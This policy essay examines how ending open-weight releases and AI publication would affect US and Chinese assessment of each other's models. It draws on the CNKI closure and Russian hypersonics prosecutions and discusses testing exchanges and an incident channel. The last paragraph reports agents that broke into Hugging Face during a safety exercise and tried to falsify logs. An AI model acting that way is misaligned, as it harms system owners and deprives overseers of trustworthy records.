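The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, and Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 about limiting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models and increasing penalties for stealing AI technology. The draft export rules of October were milder and did not restrict online services. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, took them as a reminder that Beijing can shut off the supply. Washington can do the same, as it did in June when it cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

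### Three degrees of closure

Companies could stop releasing weights but keep publishing papers. CAISI could still use online services to measure how well Chinese models solve problems, but it couldn't retrain the models or repeat a test on the same weights a year later. The United States would lose far more than China, because American companies release the weights of only their smaller models.

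Companies could also stop publishing work on capabilities (how to make models more powerful and how well they perform) while still publishing safety research. Chinese developers would probably lose more know-how than American ones, because they are behind and American universities still publish a great deal. But the United States would lose more of its ability to judge its rival. American companies report in system cards how well their models hack, so Chinese analysts could track American progress from safety documents alone. Chinese companies publish so few safety results that American analysts would have almost nothing to read about what Chinese models can do.

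If companies and institutes stopped publishing entirely, China would lose more documents, including system cards, safety frameworks and CAISI's own reports. The United States might still end up knowing less than China. American employees, courts and congressional committees would keep revealing things to the press, while China censors its press and has far more people reading foreign technical material. This comparison is uncertain, because outsiders can't judge how much of the loss American electronic spying would make up for.

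| What stops | What Americans could no longer learn | What the Chinese could no longer learn | Best substitute | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How big Chinese models are and what retraining can make them do | How smaller American models work inside | Online services | The company runs the machines, can change the model and can refuse customers |
| Weights and capability papers | How Chinese companies train their models, and at what claimed cost | New methods from American universities and companies | Online services, and leaks from staff and investors | Leakers have motives, and outsiders can rarely check their stories |
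| Everything | What Chinese institutes know about safety | How American companies test for danger, and what they find | Espionage and official dialogue | Spies can't publish their evidence, and diplomats choose what to reveal |

### What each side would miss

The most serious loss would be each side's ability to measure the other's AI for itself. Webster notes that DeepSeek showed that China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights and also closed their services to foreigners, existing measurements would soon be out of date.

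On CAISI's scale, the American frontier gained about 33 points a month in the six months to February 2026 and about 130 a month that spring. If Chinese models improved at a rate between those two after publication stopped, they would gain 200 to 780 points in six months. Starting from DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800 points, they would end up anywhere from 260 points behind GPT-5.5 to 320 points ahead of it, and an official in Washington could cite whichever estimate best supported a budget request.

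Analysts would also lose the normal flow of publications that let Flerov see that the missing fission papers were significant. If publication stopped across the field, a dozen specialists could move to a military project without anyone abroad noticing. Even after publication resumed, analysts would need a few years of ordinary output to know which gaps were unusual.

Each side would know less about the other's safety methods and would discover fewer of its own mistakes, such as those Anthropic found in R1 with its blackmail test and those CAISI found in GLM-5.2. A government that can't see its rival's precautions may also assume there are none. In the race models, a team has more reason to cut corners if it expects its competitor to be reckless.

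Finally, publication lets outsiders check exaggerated claims, including those of their own government. CAISI could correct DeepSeek's account of V4 because it had the weights. In 1962 Wiesner's panel could dismiss the CIA's warning about Soviet cybernetics partly because economists and computer scientists outside the agency already knew the Soviet work. If the warning had rested on a spy's report, far fewer people could have challenged it. Checking is often slow, as it was after R1, and people may ignore the result, but outsiders could not check the claims at all if the evidence were secret.

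### CNKI

China has already closed part of its academic literature to foreigners for a year. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an online database, holds an estimated 90 percent or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). In June 2022 China's internet regulator announced a security review of CNKI, citing personal data and sensitive information about scientific achievements, as Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* recounts. From 1 April 2023 foreign subscribers could no longer download four types of content, including dissertations, conference proceedings and patents, according to the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023).

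Foreign readers may have helped to cause the closure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing acted partly because American think tanks had alarmed it with reports based on Chinese open sources. CSET, one of the think tanks named, called the loss dismaying but said it would continue its work. AI testing could provoke a similar reaction, because each unflattering assessment of a Chinese model that CAISI publishes gives officials in Beijing another reason to question whether foreigners should have the weights.

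About 1,600 institutions outside China used CNKI. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that some of their researchers got round the block by using software that made them appear to be in China, or by buying documents from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. Others worried more about the next closure than this one. In Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens was worried by even a partial and temporary restriction when a misunderstanding between the two countries could do so much harm.

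Access to CNKI began to return in mid-March 2024, and by April subscribers could download dissertations again, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The patent database stayed shut, according to the *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023, updated 2024) from East View, CNKI's American distributor.

Nobody seems to have measured how the closure affected research about China. Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, with a March 2025 survey of 362 China scholars in Japan. About 27 percent reported obstacles to their research. The team's earlier paper, *Researching China from Japan* (2025), describes obstacles including restricted access to materials and cases in which the authorities had approached scholars' local contacts. Scholars of literature and philosophy reported relatively little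 trouble. The survey can't isolate the effect of the closure, because it covered every kind of obstacle, took place a year after CNKI had reopened, and had no earlier survey of the same scholars for comparison.

Researchers also adapt by switching research topics, which is hard to count. Rory Truex of Princeton University spent years studying China's legislature. After he could no longer return to China, he turned to surveys of political opinion and to Chinese student groups abroad, according to Radio Free Asia (2024). If many scholars do this, foreigners' knowledge of China will increasingly be limited to the topics it leaves open to study.

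Most of China's science stayed visible during the closure. Scopus, a large international index of research, listed about 604,000 Chinese publications from 2018 and 1.31 million from 2025, according to *The Securitization of Science* (2026). The share written with foreign co-authors fell from about 23 to 18 percent, but the number of such papers rose by more than half. The closure affected material written mainly for Chinese readers, such as theses. Chinese AI companies publish their main papers in English on foreign websites, so a similar closure would do little to hide their best models. It might hide franker sources, comparable to the Soviet complaints about computers that RAND's readers found useful.

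A change in what foreigners can see may also look like a change in China itself. OpenAlex, a free index of the world's research, once collected records from the Chinese database CNKI but has largely stopped. Its counts of Chinese publications therefore rise and fall over the years. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) shows that these swings disappear when the CNKI records are removed. Anyone relying on the original counts would have mistaken the swings for real changes in China's research output.

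### The Russian hypersonics scientists

Russia has discouraged publication on *hypersonic* flight, which is flight at more than five times the speed of sound, by prosecuting scientists who study it. In the summer of 2022 the authorities arrested Anatoly Maslov, a leading scientist at the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, and then the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk. By May 2023 they had also arrested a colleague, Valery Zvegintsev. All three faced treason charges.

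The men had shared their work with foreigners for years. Maslov and Shiplyuk presented an experiment at a seminar in France in 2012, and all three contributed to a 2016 book chapter about the institute's test facilities, according to Firstpost. In an open letter in May 2023, their colleagues wrote that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's material for secrets, and that "any article or report" could now lead to a treason charge. "We simply don't understand how to continue our craft," they wrote, The Moscow Times (2023) reported.

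A court later sentenced Shiplyuk to 15 years for passing secret data to China. He had said that nothing he told colleagues at a conference in Beijing was classified, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Open letter defends Russian scientists arrested for treason*. The Russian human rights organisation Memorial thinks the real reason for his prosecution was his part in Transhyberian, a project with European partners. It argues that security officers find it easier to accuse scientists of working with China because Russian scientists now have few contacts in the West. Russia tries treason cases in secret, so outsiders can't check the evidence. The authorities had already arrested another scientist, the 75-year-old Viktor Kudryavtsev, in 2018 over information sent to the Belgian institute where Transhyberian was based, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024).

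The institute had already warned in July 2022 that the prosecutions were causing an "unprecedented outflow" of young scientists from the field, according to JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022). Its staff had reason to stress the damage because they wanted their colleagues freed. But the warning is plausible, because a scientist who can't rely on official clearance is safest publishing nothing.

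This kind of closure is the hardest for a foreign analyst to interpret. If Russian papers on hypersonic flight became rarer after 2022, the cause could be a secret advance, fear of prison, emigration or the loss of Western partners. In AI, the tougher penalties for theft that Chinese officials discussed in July could have a similar effect if engineers are unsure what counts as theft. *Building a Wall Around Science* finds that tension between the United States and China has reduced the movement of people and knowledge and intimidated ethnically Chinese scholars in the United States, though the effect on their output was still small.

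### Objections

It is largely true that little would be lost in judging hacking ability, because released models already trail what companies hold back, as K3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview showed. Chinese companies may also remove more of this ability in future. The argument is weaker for ordinary work, since companies make money by selling their best models.

Intelligence services could also fill some of the gap. The best Soviet information about the atomic bomb came from spies, and a spy who stole a model's weights would give testers everything a download does. But spying is unreliable, and Beria suspected that his spies' reports were a trap. A government also can't show its secret evidence to critics who doubt it, whereas anyone can test a downloaded model. Keeping weights private makes them more worth stealing, so ending publication to protect secrets would probably lead to more break-ins.

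American developers have adopted techniques that R1 made popular, and published weights let American testers measure Chinese models, though they can't offer Chinese testers the same access in return. Some American officials argue that openness mainly helps the country that is behind. That is a good reason for American companies to keep their training recipes private, as they already do, but a poor reason for Americans to want Chinese companies to stop publishing, because China is the country that is behind.

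The best objection is that some weights are too dangerous to release. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might make the same judgement about its own models that the United States had made about Mythos. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm. If a model would let criminals shut down hospitals, a more accurate estimate of Chinese progress is not worth the damage. But a foreign government needs only one copy to test a model, so testing does not require posting the weights online for everybody.

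### Halfway measures

Companies could publish test results and keep the weights private. American companies do this in their system cards, but the results are only claims unless someone independent runs the tests. A company could make its claims easier to check later by publishing a *hash* of the model, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The hash wouldn't verify the scores by itself, but if the company later released the weights or let in an inspector, outsiders could use it to confirm that the company hadn't swapped the model since the test.

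Delaying the release of weights gives defenders time to repair their systems. It would also keep companies fairly honest, because outsiders could rerun the benchmarks a few months after launch. But the results would be old by then, and the company could decide in the meantime not to release the weights.

Governments that restrict AI research could exempt safety work, but the exemption would be hard to define because some safety work, such as protection against hijacking, also has military uses. Exempting a short list of topics, such as failures found in testing and ways to measure refusals, would probably work better than exempting "safety" in general. The exemption would protect ideas more than experiments, since studies like the one by Arditi's team need the model's weights. Researchers would also need to trust it, and the Novosibirsk institute's clearance of its papers for release didn't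 protect the men who wrote them.

The best substitute for releasing the weights would be to let the other country's institute test a closed model on the developer's computers, as British scientists did when they measured the Soviet T-3 tokamak. But the developer could record the questions, so CAISI could use a private test such as PortBench only once before Z.ai could train on it. Each side would also worry that the visitors were learning how to build a better model.

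It would be easier for each institute to test its own country's models with the same software and exchange the results. Testers in Shanghai and Washington already use Britain's Inspect program. Each side would still have to trust the other to report honestly, but publishing the tests would make cheating harder, especially if the results didn't match what customers saw. Britain's institute could also test closed models from both countries, if both governments let it.

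The official dialogue announced in September 2026 is the most advanced of these measures and the least specific. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both versions, the governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

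The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If publication stopped, that could help each government understand the other's test scores. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), but neither government can confirm from the other's commercial models that this is happening. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific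 summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026), so a treaty with inspections looks unlikely for now.

The incident channel could still warn the other government within hours, which publication can't do. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models did this inside the United States, breaking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and trying to falsify the logs. If such agents reached a Chinese network, Washington could call Beijing to say that the attack was an accident. Chinese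 officials would have good reason to doubt this explanation, but it would be much easier to believe if their own specialists could examine published reports.
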